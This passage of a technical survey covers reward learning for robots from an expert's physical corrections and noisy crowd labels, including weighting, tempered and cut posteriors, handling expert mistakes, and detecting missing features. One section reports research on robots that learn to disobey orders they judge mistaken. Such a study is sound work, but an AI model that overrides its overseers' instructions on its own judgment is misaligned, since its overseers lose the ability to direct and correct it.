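A designer with some trusted labels can use them to decide which other labels deserve weight, instead of pooling them all together. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, did this for reward models that score chatbot answers. They gave every training label its own weight, trained a model on the weighted labels, and measured its error on a small trusted set. They then calculated how a slight change in each weight would have changed that error, adjusted the weights, and repeated the process.

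In one experiment, researchers combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the human labels 68% of the time. With equal weights, the mixture did better than Gemini's labels alone but no better than the human labels alone. With learned weights, the mixture did best. The researchers also varied the ratio of human labels to labels that the collecting site had flagged as bot activity or deliberate sabotage. The flagged labels did more damage when they made up a larger share of the data, and learned weights undid the damage in almost all cases.

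Driss and colleagues also argue theoretically for using trusted labels this way. In a simplified linear problem, the large source is correct on half of the possible inputs and off by a fixed amount on the other half. A learner that trains on this source and then fine-tunes on a few trusted labels keeps some error however much data the source supplies, because the trusted labels are too few to undo the bias. If the learner instead uses the same trusted labels to select examples from the source, its error tends to zero. The proof assumes that the learner can always find the best selection and that part of the source is correct. If the camera hid the laptop from every rater, for example, no choice of weights could recover what the expert knows about laptops.

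The trusted sets in these experiments were also much larger than a few pushes, with 3,000 labels in one and 6,796 in the other. In a further test, Driss and colleagues got better results by using only 250 trusted labels to set the weights and training on the rest than by training on all of them. But three corrections still can't determine thousands of separate weights. They might determine one weight for each group of raters, for example by showing that raters with a side view agree with the expert and those with a top view don't.

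*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) applies a similar idea on a larger scale. In the second stage of its process, a reward model trained only on human-verified labels helps select which preference pairs to keep from a much larger set. The verified labels therefore influence which unverified pairs are kept, and adding more unverified pairs doesn't automatically reduce that influence.

### Tempered posteriors

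Statisticians can also limit a data source whose model they don't trust by using a power posterior, or tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. Raising only the crowd's likelihood to the power 0.1 multiplies its log-likelihood by 0.1. The 1,000 labels then provide 2 nats instead of 20, and the expert's pushes outweigh them by 10 nats.

Setting w to 10 gives the same winner but inflates its lead to 100 nats. Tempering the crowd avoids this false confidence, so it is usually the better choice when the crowd is the source in doubt. But it fails at the same volume, because 6,000 labels at a tenth of their strength again provide 12 nats. In *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023) proved more generally that, for a single dataset, the mean of a power posterior with a constant power becomes equivalent to the ordinary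 maximum likelihood estimate as data accumulate. Constant tempering therefore doesn't remove a shared bias that distorts that estimate.

The power applied to the crowd's likelihood has to shrink as the crowd grows. One option is M/(M + N), which keeps N labels from ever counting as more than M. With M = 300, a 60–40 crowd of any size provides at most 6 nats, so it can't outweigh the expert's 12. If the raters' errors are correlated, M can be interpreted as the limit on how many independent labels the crowd can equal. When every pair of labels has correlation c, N labels carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)c) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/c. At a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 99 independent ones.

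The designer still has to choose M, and the crowd's labels may not help, because a shared bias can look like a real preference. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015), which develops a related method for models that are only approximately right, also leaves open how to infer its main setting from data.

### Cut posteriors

A cut posterior goes further and prevents the crowd from influencing certain weights at all. Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, describe it for two sources of data. Let φ be the weights that the expert's corrections address, such as the laptop penalty, and ψ the remaining weights. Ordinary Bayesian inference gives

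P(φ, ψ | all data) = P(φ | expert, crowd) · P(ψ | φ, crowd)

The cut posterior changes only the first factor:

P_cut(φ, ψ) = P(φ | expert) · P(ψ | φ, crowd)

The robot learns the laptop penalty from the expert alone, then uses that penalty when learning the other weights from the crowd. The belief about p no longer concentrates at 0.4, because the crowd has no influence on it, and its width depends only on the expert's pushes.

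Nott and colleagues illustrate the benefit with 100 groups of ten measurements. The model assumes that the groups' true averages cluster around zero, but one lies far outside the expected range. This distorts the ordinary estimate of the noise in that group's measurements, even though the faulty assumption concerns only the averages. A cut posterior that estimates the noise from the scatter within each group was more accurate over 100 simulated datasets.

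The drawback is that three pushes may provide very little information about φ. Carmona and Nicholls therefore proposed a partial cut in *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020), where an influence parameter between 0 and 1 tempers the suspect source's effect on φ. A value of 0 gives the full cut, and 1 gives ordinary inference. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that if the suspect model is only slightly wrong, using it may add a moderate bias but greatly reduce the uncertainty. Nott and colleagues call the choice of this parameter an open question. Any constant value above zero also has the weakness of constant tempering, so a designer would have to keep lowering it as the crowd grows.

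Comparing the two posteriors can at least reveal a conflict. Nott and colleagues describe a check that measures how far the ordinary posterior for φ is from the cut one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In the cup example with 1,000 labels, the expert's pushes alone make A almost certain, while the pooled data do the same for B, and the divergence is about 12 nats. If the crowd had agreed with the expert, the divergence would be close to zero. A robot could ask the expert another question when the divergence is large, before acting on either answer.

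The theory of cut posteriors assumes the trusted source is sound. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) restricts its analysis to cases where only the second source's model is wrong. If the expert's push was a mistake, a full cut also stops the crowd from correcting it.

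## What happens when the expert is wrong

Even a careful expert will eventually push the robot the wrong way. If each correction independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the probability of at least one error in twenty corrections is 64%. With a 1% chance, it is 18%. With only three corrections, these probabilities fall to 14% and 3% respectively, but if one correction is wrong, the robot has very little to check it against.

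Suppose candidate A is true in the cup example, and one of the expert's three pushes goes the wrong way, off the detour and onto the short path. Her two good pushes rule out B and the bad one rules out A, so hard constraints leave the feasible set empty. In the likelihood design, the bad push cancels one good push, so A still leads by 4 nats, or about 55 to 1, before the robot counts any crowd labels.

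If the bad push is the only one, hard constraints leave B as the sole candidate, with no sign that anything is wrong. A likelihood weight of w instead gives B a lead of 4w nats. Each crowd label carries 0.1 nats, so labels for the detour have to outnumber labels for the short path by 40w to cancel that lead. Raters who behave as the choice model assumes pick the detour 52.5% of the time, an average surplus of 5 labels in every 100, so cancelling the lead takes about 800w labels.

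| Treatment of one wrong push | Surplus of correct labels needed | Total labels from an unbiased crowd |
|---|---|---|
| β = 4, w = 1 | 40 | 800 |
| β = 4, w = 10 | 400 | 8,000 |
| β = 4, w = 100 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| β = 400 with a 10% error floor | About 30 | About 590 |
| Hard constraint | No number is enough | No number is enough |

### The trade-off in the weight

A weight large enough to stop a biased crowd from overruling a correct expert also makes it harder for an accurate crowd to correct a mistaken one. The expert's three good pushes needed a weight w of about 16.7 to outweigh 10,000 labels split 60–40 against them. At that weight, an unbiased crowd needs more than 13,000 labels to undo a single bad push. The robot can't apply the weight only to her good pushes because it can't tell which ones are good.

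If the expert makes an error and only the crowd can correct it, a very large weight is nearly as brittle as a hard constraint. It is much less brittle if the expert can still give corrections, because the weight w multiplies her good pushes as well as her bad ones. One good push then cancels one equally informative bad push at any w. Under hard constraints, the same good push would leave no reward function that satisfies both.

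To choose a weight, the designer must estimate whether the expert or the crowd is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the crowd is so large that it favours the wrong candidate only if the raters share a bias, and the designer gives that a 10% chance. The expert has made one correction, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the crowd disagrees with her. If candidates A and B were equally likely at first, the odds that she is right are 0.95 × 0.1 to 0.05 × 0.9, or about 2 to 1. If a shared bias has only a 1% chance, the odds are about 5 to 1 against her. Three corrections in the same direction would make her much more likely to be right than the crowd in both cases, provided the errors in her corrections are independent.

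This calculation doesn't depend on the number of crowd labels. A designer who believes these figures should cap the crowd's total evidence, at about 2.2 nats for a 10% chance of bias, and leave the expert's weight w at 1. The crowd can then still overturn a doubtful correction, but not a series of good ones.

### What the theory of online prediction adds

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) studies the same trade-off in a more general setting. Applied to this problem, the setting is a robot that has N candidate reward functions and repeatedly predicts which of two paths the expert prefers. The expert then gives her answer, and each wrong prediction counts as a mistake.

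The halving algorithm treats each expert answer as a hard constraint. It predicts by majority vote among the candidates that have agreed with every answer so far, then discards those that the new answer contradicts. Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so if one of the N original candidates agrees with every answer, the robot makes at most log₂N mistakes, or ten with 1,024 candidates. If every candidate disagrees with some answer, the algorithm can discard them all and have nothing left to predict with.

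The weighted majority algorithm keeps candidates that disagree with the expert. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and the robot predicts the answer with the most total weight behind it. After a wrong prediction, the robot multiplies the weight of each candidate that disagreed with the expert by a fixed factor f between 0 and 1. Setting f to 0 gives the halving algorithm, which eliminates those candidates.

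The proof is short. When the robot predicts wrongly, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, so the total falls to at most (1 + f)/2 of its previous value. After M wrong predictions, it is at most N((1 + f)/2)^M. But if the best candidate disagreed with only m of the expert's answers, its own weight is still at least f^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. Solving for M gives

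M ≤ [log₂N + m · log₂(1/f)] / log₂(2/(1 + f))

With f = 1/2, this works out to about 2.41(m + log₂N). For 1,024 candidates, the largest possible numbers of wrong predictions are:

| Factor f | Best candidate always agrees | It disagrees once | It disagrees 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (halving) | 10 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.01 | 10 | 16 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 15 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 26 | 48 |

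A small f does almost no harm when the expert is perfect, but it makes each of her errors much more harmful. Evidence of 4 nats corresponds to f = 0.018, and each error then raises the limit on wrong predictions by up to about 6. Multiplying the evidence by w = 10 raises that figure to about 58. Once f is small, the increase per error grows almost exactly in proportion to w.

These limits hold for any sequence of answers, so they don't depend on a model of how the expert errs. But they are loose. An expert who gives five corrections can't expose 16 wrong predictions, so for her the formula shows the direction of the trade-off but little about its size. The formula also counts any disagreement with her answers as a mistake, even when her answer is false. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Helmbold and Warmuth later obtained a better worst-case limit by using sums of binomials as weights.

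Littlestone and Warmuth also describe a version for cases where the best candidate changes over time. It stops reducing a candidate's weight once that weight is a small enough share of the total. This would suit an expert who misunderstands the task for a while and then realises her mistake. Suppose she makes five bad pushes in the cup example, and the robot reweights A and B after each one. Without the limit, A needs five good pushes to match B's weight. If the robot stops reducing a weight once it falls below 1% of the total, A needs only two.

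### Asking more than once

Repeating each question and taking the majority answer also protects against slips, but it takes more of the expert's time. With a 5% error rate, asking each question three times cuts the chance of ending up with a wrong answer to at least one of twenty questions from 64% to 14%.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) compares reweighting with repeating each question. The reweighting learner picks the question that splits the candidates most evenly, then multiplies the weight of those that disagree with the answer by an assumed error rate and the weight of the rest by one minus that rate. Under conditions that linear reward functions can meet, the number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The paper's upper bound for repeated questions is worse by a logarithmic factor, because that method spends the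 same effort on every question, including those that later answers would have settled.

The proof requires the assumed error rate to be higher than the true one. For 1,000 candidates and a true rate of 5%, Nowak's formula guarantees the right answer with 95% probability after about 250 questions if the designer assumes 6%. Assuming 19%, which is close to the best choice for this formula, reduces that to 66 questions, and assuming 30% raises it only to 79. As with the rationality coefficient, overestimating the expert does more harm than underestimating her. These numbers compare only guarantees, and a learner may do much better in practice.

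Both methods assume that errors are independent, even when the robot repeats a question. That is reasonable for slips of the hand, but an expert who thinks the closed laptop is a tray will give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose 4% of her corrections are slips and another 1% come from such misunderstandings. However often the robot repeats each question, about 1% of its majority answers will still be wrong, so a set of twenty has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

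### Repairing an empty feasible set

If the true reward function is in the hypothesis space and the robot has interpreted each correction correctly, an empty feasible set means the expert made at least one error. The obvious repair is to remove as few constraints as possible. In the earlier case of three good pushes and an accidental knock, this removes the constraint from the knock.

*Faster Maximum Feasible Subsystem Solutions for Dense Constraint Matrices* (2021) describes finding the smallest set of constraints to remove as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. For systems of linear equations, *Resolving Infeasibility of Linear Systems* (2022) cites a proof that even getting within a constant factor of the smallest set is NP-hard. Corrections produce inequalities, and *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) notes that this version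 of the problem is also hard to approximate. Practical heuristics remove constraints one at a time until the rest are consistent.

This difficulty hardly matters when expert corrections are scarce. With twenty corrections, there are only 1,350 ways to remove one, two or three of them, and a computer can check every one. The difficulty would be serious if the designer also turned thousands of crowd labels into constraints.

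Removing as few constraints as possible to restore consistency may discard a correct one. Suppose the true laptop penalty is p = 1. The expert correctly pushes the arm onto a 5-unit detour, which requires p ≥ 0.5, and correctly pushes it off an 8-unit detour, which requires p ≤ 2. She then mistakenly pushes it onto a 10-unit detour, which requires p ≥ 3. Removing either of the last two constraints restores consistency, so the robot may discard the correct p ≤ 2 and keep the mistaken p ≥ 3.

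The robot can use the conflict to decide what to ask about. Here p ≤ 2 and p ≥ 3 form an irreducible infeasible subset, a group of conflicting constraints that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. At least one correction in such a group must be false. With linear constraints, the group has at most one more member than there are unknown weights, so a robot with five unknown weights needs to recheck at most six corrections, however many it has collected. It can show the expert those runs again and ask which pushes she still stands by. This is a much better use of her time than repeating every question, and it avoids weakening every correction in the batch, as lowering a vote threshold would.

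### Errors that leave the set non-empty

Many errors never cause a conflict. If the expert with p = 1 mistakenly pushes the arm onto a 7-unit detour, she rules out every value below 1.5, including the true one. If the starting range was 0 to 4, the values from 1.5 to 4 remain, so the robot has no reason to ask her anything. It then uses the midpoint, 2.75, accepts detours of up to 9.5 units, and can lose 3.5 points on a single run.

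A conflict appears only if a later correction contradicts the mistake, and an expert who gives few corrections may never make one that does. In the cutting method of Jin and colleagues, a conflict can't appear because every cut leaves some values in the range. Another sign of a mistake is a guess that keeps approaching the edge of the range without passing it. Suppose the robot first guesses a penalty of 2 and the expert mistakenly pushes for a larger one, so the robot keeps the range from 2 to 4. All her later pushes are correct and favor a smaller penalty. The guess moves from 3 to 2.5 to 2.25, getting closer to 2 but never passing it.

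If the true value were equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining range, six pushes in a row towards the same edge would happen only one time in 32. The robot could treat such a run as a warning and ask again about the correction that created the edge. The pattern would be harder to see with several weights, and a true value close to the edge also produces it, so such a run can justify asking again but not an automatic repair.

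### Errors in the labels used to judge the crowd

An expert's mistake can also spread when the robot uses her inputs to decide how far to trust everyone else. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for reward models that score chatbot answers as good or bad. For each answer x, a network estimates μ, the chance that a rater marks a good answer as bad, and ν, the chance that a rater marks a bad answer as good. If the recorded label is r (1 for good, 0 for bad), the corrected label is

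r̂ = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

The network adjusts its estimates until the corrected labels match a small clean set, comparing answers that are similar in content. The reward model then trains on all the noisy labels with a loss that accounts for the estimated errors. Pan and colleagues prove that this loss is right on average if the estimates of μ and ν are correct.

In their tests, the clean set was 5% of the training data, and the researchers flipped some of the remaining labels, with a different probability for each answer. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the share of variance that the reward model explained rose from 0.65 with uncorrected labels to 0.80. On HelpSteer, it rose from −0.19, which is worse than always predicting the average, to 0.34. This is good evidence that a few accurate labels can make a large noisy set much more useful.

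The main experiments vary the size of the clean set but not its accuracy. Random errors in it would probably just make the crowd look less reliable than it is. A systematic error could do more harm, because the network would learn that raters who correctly disagree with the expert are wrong, and would then wrongly change their labels on similar answers. The formula can also magnify a bad estimate. If μ and ν are both 0.4, it turns a label of 1 into 3 and a label of 0 into −2. A mistaken clean label can change how the learner interprets many other labels, whereas a mistaken push counts only once in the pooled posterior.

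### Tests with noisy corrections

Metz and colleagues directly tested the effect of noise in corrections, but only in simulation. They trained reward models on datasets of 10,000 trajectory segments for each of six feedback types, then trained agents on the learned rewards. Noise generally made the learned reward less accurate. But on HalfCheetah, a running task, moderate noise sometimes improved the agent's performance, particularly when the feedback consisted of corrections.

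Metz and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the model from overemphasizing pairs that are almost equally good. This could work as it does in the cup example, where perfectly consistent pushes onto the 5-unit detour make a Boltzmann model exaggerate the laptop penalty. If one push in twenty goes the other way, the best-fitting penalty at β = 4 is 0.87, close to A's true value of 1.

This is a poor guide to how one error affects learning from a handful of corrections. The datasets were thousands of times larger, and the noise mostly reversed preferences between segments with similar scores, where a mistake matters little. The model also used a likelihood instead of hard constraints. Some researchers have tried to make learning from single pushes more robust. For example, Ngui and colleagues mention StROL, which analyses the stability of the robot's learning rule to make it less sensitive to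 noisy and suboptimal feedback.

### Whether the robot should obey a mistaken order

Earlier researchers studied what a robot should do when it suspects an error. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who knows the reward function and orders the robot to take one action at each step. The robot learns about the reward from the orders and may disobey them. The paper measures the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that always obeys.

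It can be proved that the best robot acts on its average belief about the reward weights, and that it always obeys only if the person never errs. If the person never errs, every order is a true constraint, and the robot considers only weights that satisfy all the orders. If the person does err, a robot with the right model never does worse on average than an obedient one, and eventually does better.

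The simulations used ten actions, ten features and a noisy person with β = 0.5. A robot that used the best-fitting reward function gained an advantage over the obedient robot, and it became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders. With a noisier person, the robot learned more slowly but could eventually gain a larger advantage. Research on when robots should refuse orders has continued, and a later benchmark, *When Robots Say No* (2025), cites this work.

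The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a robot can stop when the expert pushes it and still treat the push as fallible evidence about the reward. A hard constraint, however, makes every later plan follow the correction, even if the expert made it by accident.

Milli and colleagues also found that the best-fitting reward function leads to the same actions even if the robot has the wrong β, because a different β only rescales the reward weights. But a wrong β can change the actions of a robot that averages over its beliefs, because β determines how strongly the orders count relative to its prior. The same problem arises when a designer adds labels from a crowd, because the expert's β then determines how strongly her corrections count relative to those labels.

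The robot's advantage over an obedient robot depended on having the right features. When it had irrelevant extra ones, it obeyed more often and still did better than the obedient robot in the long run. When it lacked features that the person cared about, it obeyed too little and could do worse than the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore had the robot obey its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether the reward function that best fitted that order alone would have led to the same action. With the right features, it almost always would. If too many orders failed this check, the robot kept obeying. In the simulations, the check improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

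## What happens when a correct correction is misread

An expert can push a robot's arm exactly where it should go and still teach the robot the wrong thing. This happens if the designer left out the feature the expert cares about, because then no reward function the robot can learn describes her reason for pushing. It can also happen if her push changes several features when she meant to change only one. The robot could still learn the right reward function in that case, but it may infer a different one.

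Suppose the cup-carrying robot's reward has features for path length and height above the table, but none for laptops. Its starting weights are −1 on length and −0.5 on height, because a cup dropped from higher up makes more mess. The arm starts moving low across the desk, and the expert lifts the cup away from a laptop. Her correction raises the length total from 4 to 5 and the height total from 4 to 6. Under the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, with α = 0.5, the weights become −0.5 and +0.5. Height now increases the reward, so the robot carries the cup high over every table, with or without a laptop.

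A hard constraint makes the same mistake permanent. With the length weight at −1, the constraint from the lift requires a height weight of at least 0.5, so the robot discards every reward function that would keep the cup low. The proof that no cut removes the true weights doesn't help, because the true reward function is not in the hypothesis space.

The expert then sees the arm holding the cup high over an empty table and presses it down. The height total falls from 8 to 4 and the length stays the same, so this push requires a height weight of 0 or less. Both of her pushes were right, yet no height weight satisfies both. If the robot drops one constraint to restore consistency, as it might after a real slip, it discards a correct push. A weighted learner with a very large β settles on a height weight of about 0, which loses the fewest points over the two pushes. The robot then takes the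 short path over the laptop again, and the cup's height no longer affects its choice of path.

### One feature at a time

One remedy for pushes that change too much is the rule described earlier, under which the robot updates only the feature that changed most. Bajcsy and three co-authors proposed it in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley reprinted the paper's abstract in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018).

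This rule works when the intended feature is one the robot already represents and her push changes it more than any other. In the lifted-cup case, height changed by 2 and length by 1, so the rule changes the height weight but not the length weight. The new weights are −1 and +0.5, and the robot still learns to hold the cup high. The rule always attributes her push to a listed feature, even when she meant to change a feature that isn't on the list.

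### Estimating confidence from a single push

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) aims to let a robot detect when none of its features explains a person's push. In the paper's example, a person pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people, so it learns to move closer to the table. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to demonstrations and reports the same experiments on corrections, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

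In earlier sections, β described how reliable a person is. Here the robot estimates β separately for each input, as a measure of how well any of its reward functions can explain what the person did. Bobu and colleagues call this situational confidence. Ideally, the robot would keep a joint belief over θ and β. If every θ fits the input badly, the belief moves towards low values of β, where all choices are about equally likely. The input then provides almost no information about θ, so the robot keeps the weights it had.

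That calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing an arm. The faster version relies on the idea that people don't waste effort. The robot takes the feature change that the push produced and finds the smallest push, u\*, that would have produced the same change. It compares this with the actual push, u:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here k is the number of directions a person can push in, and λ is the cost of effort. The formula gives the value of β that makes the push most probable. If a much smaller push would have changed the feature just as much, the person was probably trying to do something else.

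For an arm that people can push only sideways or upwards, k is 2. With λ = 1, and with height as the feature in question, three ways of moving the cup off the laptop give very different estimates:

| Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u\*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sideways, 1 up | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1 sideways, 3 up | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 straight up | 9 | 9 | No upper limit |

The robot correctly assigns low confidence to height as the explanation for a mostly sideways push. But if the expert lifts the cup straight up for a reason the robot has no feature for, her push is still the most efficient way to change the cup's height, so the robot assigns full confidence to height and makes a full but incorrect update. The estimator can detect a missing feature only when the push moves the arm in a way the known features don't account for.

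To turn β̂ into a decision, the robot needs to know what values to expect. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew and fitted one distribution of β̂ to the well-explained pushes and another to the rest, separately for each feature. In the reward notation used here, the update becomes

θ̂(new) = θ̂(old) + α · g · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

where g lies between 0 and 1 and is roughly the probability that the known features explain the push. At g = 1 this is the ordinary update, and at g = 0 the robot learns nothing. If g were 0.1 for the sideways push in the table, and the height total still rose by 2, the height weight would move from −0.5 to −0.4 instead of to +0.5.

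### The manipulator study

The data for those distributions came from 12 people who pushed a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. Each push was meant to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. The robot did no learning at this stage. Bobu and colleagues later computed what β̂ would have been if the robot had known only some of these features. It was significantly higher for pushes aimed at a known feature than for pushes aimed at an unknown one (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have learned incorrectly from them.

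Twelve participants then corrected the arm while it learned, once with the ordinary update and once with the discounted one, without knowing how either worked. In two of the four tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. The researchers showed every participant the path to teach, so that differences in taste wouldn't affect the results.

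One measure was regret, which here means the gap in feature totals between the ideal path and the robot's path. The other was the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is large when they swing back and forth.

| Comparison of discounted and ordinary updates | Feature missing | Feature known |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with discounting (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
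| Distance the weights moved | Shorter with discounting (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the discounted update (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle avoids learning something false but still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

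This is good evidence that discounting reduces the damage from a missing feature. It is weaker evidence that discounting does no harm when the features are complete, since a study of 12 people could easily miss a small effect. The method also has to be calibrated with labelled pushes, a step Bobu and colleagues couldn't yet automate.

A push that reveals a missing feature may be the most useful correction an expert gives, but this method discards it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in collaborative tasks the robot could stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low under every hypothesis. When an expert gives only five corrections, asking seems much better than silently ignoring one.

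### When another feature explains the input

The 2020 paper's tests on demonstrations show that a known feature can easily stand in for a missing one. Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. The robot's model included efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop as features, with 19 possible sets of weights and nine possible values of β from 0.01 to 100.

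When participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked, its confidence was low for every set of weights. But after the researchers changed the starting position, some paths that avoided the person happened to avoid the laptop too. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other paths in the same test did not avoid the laptop, and given all 12 demonstrations, the robot's confidence stayed low.

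Low confidence can also occur when the robot has the right feature. To keep the cup close to the table, the mathematically best path drops straight down and then stays just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so one demonstration looked like noise, but all 12 together identified the feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. They also warn that a more expressive hypothesis space makes detection harder, because some reward function will fit almost any single input. A robot using a neural network might therefore need many varied corrections to tell that none of its explanations was right.

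A warning is more useful if the robot can act on it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had people teach the missing feature separately. The robot learned the feature from the raw state and added it to the reward function. This took less data and generalised better than a deep inverse reinforcement learning method that did not single out the missing feature. In the case of the lifted cup, the expert would spend some of her time teaching the robot what "near the laptop" means, after which her original push would make sense to it.

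### A certificate from the constraint side

With hard constraints, the robot can instead look for trouble in the shape of the feasible set. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, extended the directional cutting method in this way. Model predictive control (MPC) means that the robot plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and plans again. The task's cost J is known, and the robot learns only a safety limit, g(ξ; θ) ≤ 0, which the planned path must respect. The evidence therefore bears on reward constraints only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because the planner turns the limit into part of its cost:

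B(ξ; θ) = J(ξ) − κ · ln(−g(ξ; θ))

The logarithm makes the penalty rise without limit as the path approaches the edge of the safe region, and κ sets how early the rise begins.

Each correction gives two inequalities. The first is the familiar claim that the nudge, on average, points towards lower B. The second comes from timing. People usually step in before a crash, so the robot assumes its current plan is still inside the safe region. Both inequalities are linear in θ, and the robot chooses its next guess as in the earlier method.

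The limit on the number of corrections has the same form as before, but with a ball of acceptable weights, of radius ρ, in place of the small cube. In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, a starting box 8 units wide and ρ = 0.02, the limit is about 16. (Xie and colleagues give 17.28 because they leave out the factor of π in the area of a circle.) Over 50 runs, the robot needed 11.8 corrections on average.

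Xie and colleagues prove that if the box contains no acceptable weights, the feasible set shrinks towards zero volume on the boundary of the box as the number of corrections goes to infinity. In practice, the robot checks its guess when it reaches the correction limit and declares the hypothesis space misspecified if the guess is very close to a side of the box. When they tested this on the pendulum with a box too small to contain the true weights, the guesses moved steadily towards the boundary, and the algorithm stopped after the seventh correction.

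This test used the right features but put their weights out of range. If a feature is missing, no box of weights is large enough to fix the problem. Suppose the robot has no feature for laptops, and the cup's planned height equals the height weight, which can range from 0 to 4. The expert wants a height of 3 over laptops and 1 elsewhere, and the robot's first guess is 2. Over a laptop she lifts the cup, so the robot keeps 2 to 4 and guesses 3. Over an empty table she presses it down, leaving 2 to 3. If she keeps alternating, the guess settles near 2.67, which is too low for laptops and too high for everything else. That guess is far from both ends of the original range, so the boundary check would report success.

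### Teaching a drone and a pouring arm

Fifteen people from Arizona State University tested the method in two simulated games, teaching a drone to fly through a narrow gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot. The robots didn't know where the obstacles were, and the participants corrected them using the keyboard. A trial failed if the participant made more than 25 corrections or gave up. The same people then taught a real Franka arm to pour more than 50 grams of water into a sink while moving past it, with a limit of 15 corrections. The nozzle stayed sealed during teaching.

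| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Corrections in a successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate (simulated) | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Arm and slot (simulated) | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring (real arm) | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

People can teach a usable safety limit with a modest number of nudges. These studies didn't compare the method with any other or test whether the robot could detect a misspecified hypothesis space, so the only evidence for the certificate is the proof and the pendulum experiment.

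Xie and colleagues attribute most of the failures to wrong corrections. One participant mistakenly pressed "up" at the start of a drone trial and couldn't fix the drone's motion afterwards. The boundary check wouldn't find a mistake like this, because the edge the mistake creates is usually inside the box.

The learned limit could also be incomplete even when trials succeeded. All the drone's targets were above the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge. The learned limit matched that edge but missed the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a target is below the gate.

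### How soon each remedy responds

The confidence estimate can reduce the effect of the very first misread push, whereas the certificate needs enough corrections to shrink the feasible set almost to nothing. For a simulated two-jointed arm with five weights, each between −3 and 3, and ρ = 0.2, the limit is 69 corrections. An expert who gives three to five will never reach it, so the robot treats every misread push as fact.

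But a single push can be perfectly efficient even when it is about something the robot doesn't represent, like the straight lift. Only later pushes can expose the robot's misreading. The fast version of the confidence estimate evaluates each push separately, so it can also miss the conflict between pushes. A full joint belief over θ and β would eventually reflect that conflict, because no single height weight explains why she lifts the cup in one room and lowers it in another.

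A designer who wants hard constraints could therefore estimate β̂ before making each cut. If the estimate is low, the robot would leave the feasible set alone and ask what the push was for. Xie and colleagues suggest a similar statistical filter as future work, to remove mistaken corrections before they become cuts. The robot should also store the original pushes and the settings in which they happened, because it can't reinterpret the pushes from the inequalities alone if someone later adds a laptop feature.

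### Adding words to the push

People often explain themselves while they correct a robot. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *QuickLAP*, use what the person says to work out which features a push was meant to change. A language model reads the utterance together with the feature changes, the current weights and a description of the scene. It first marks the relevant features. In a second step, it proposes a shift s for each weight and states how confident it is. The update for each feature is

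θ̂(new) = θ̂(old) + [v · ΔΦ + s] / (Λv + 1)

ΔΦ is the change in the feature, and v is small when the language model is confident and large when it is unsure. Λ is large for features the person didn't mention, so their weights barely change. For a relevant feature, the weight moves by about s when the language model is confident. When it is unsure, the weight moves by about ΔΦ/Λ, which is essentially the ordinary update from the push.

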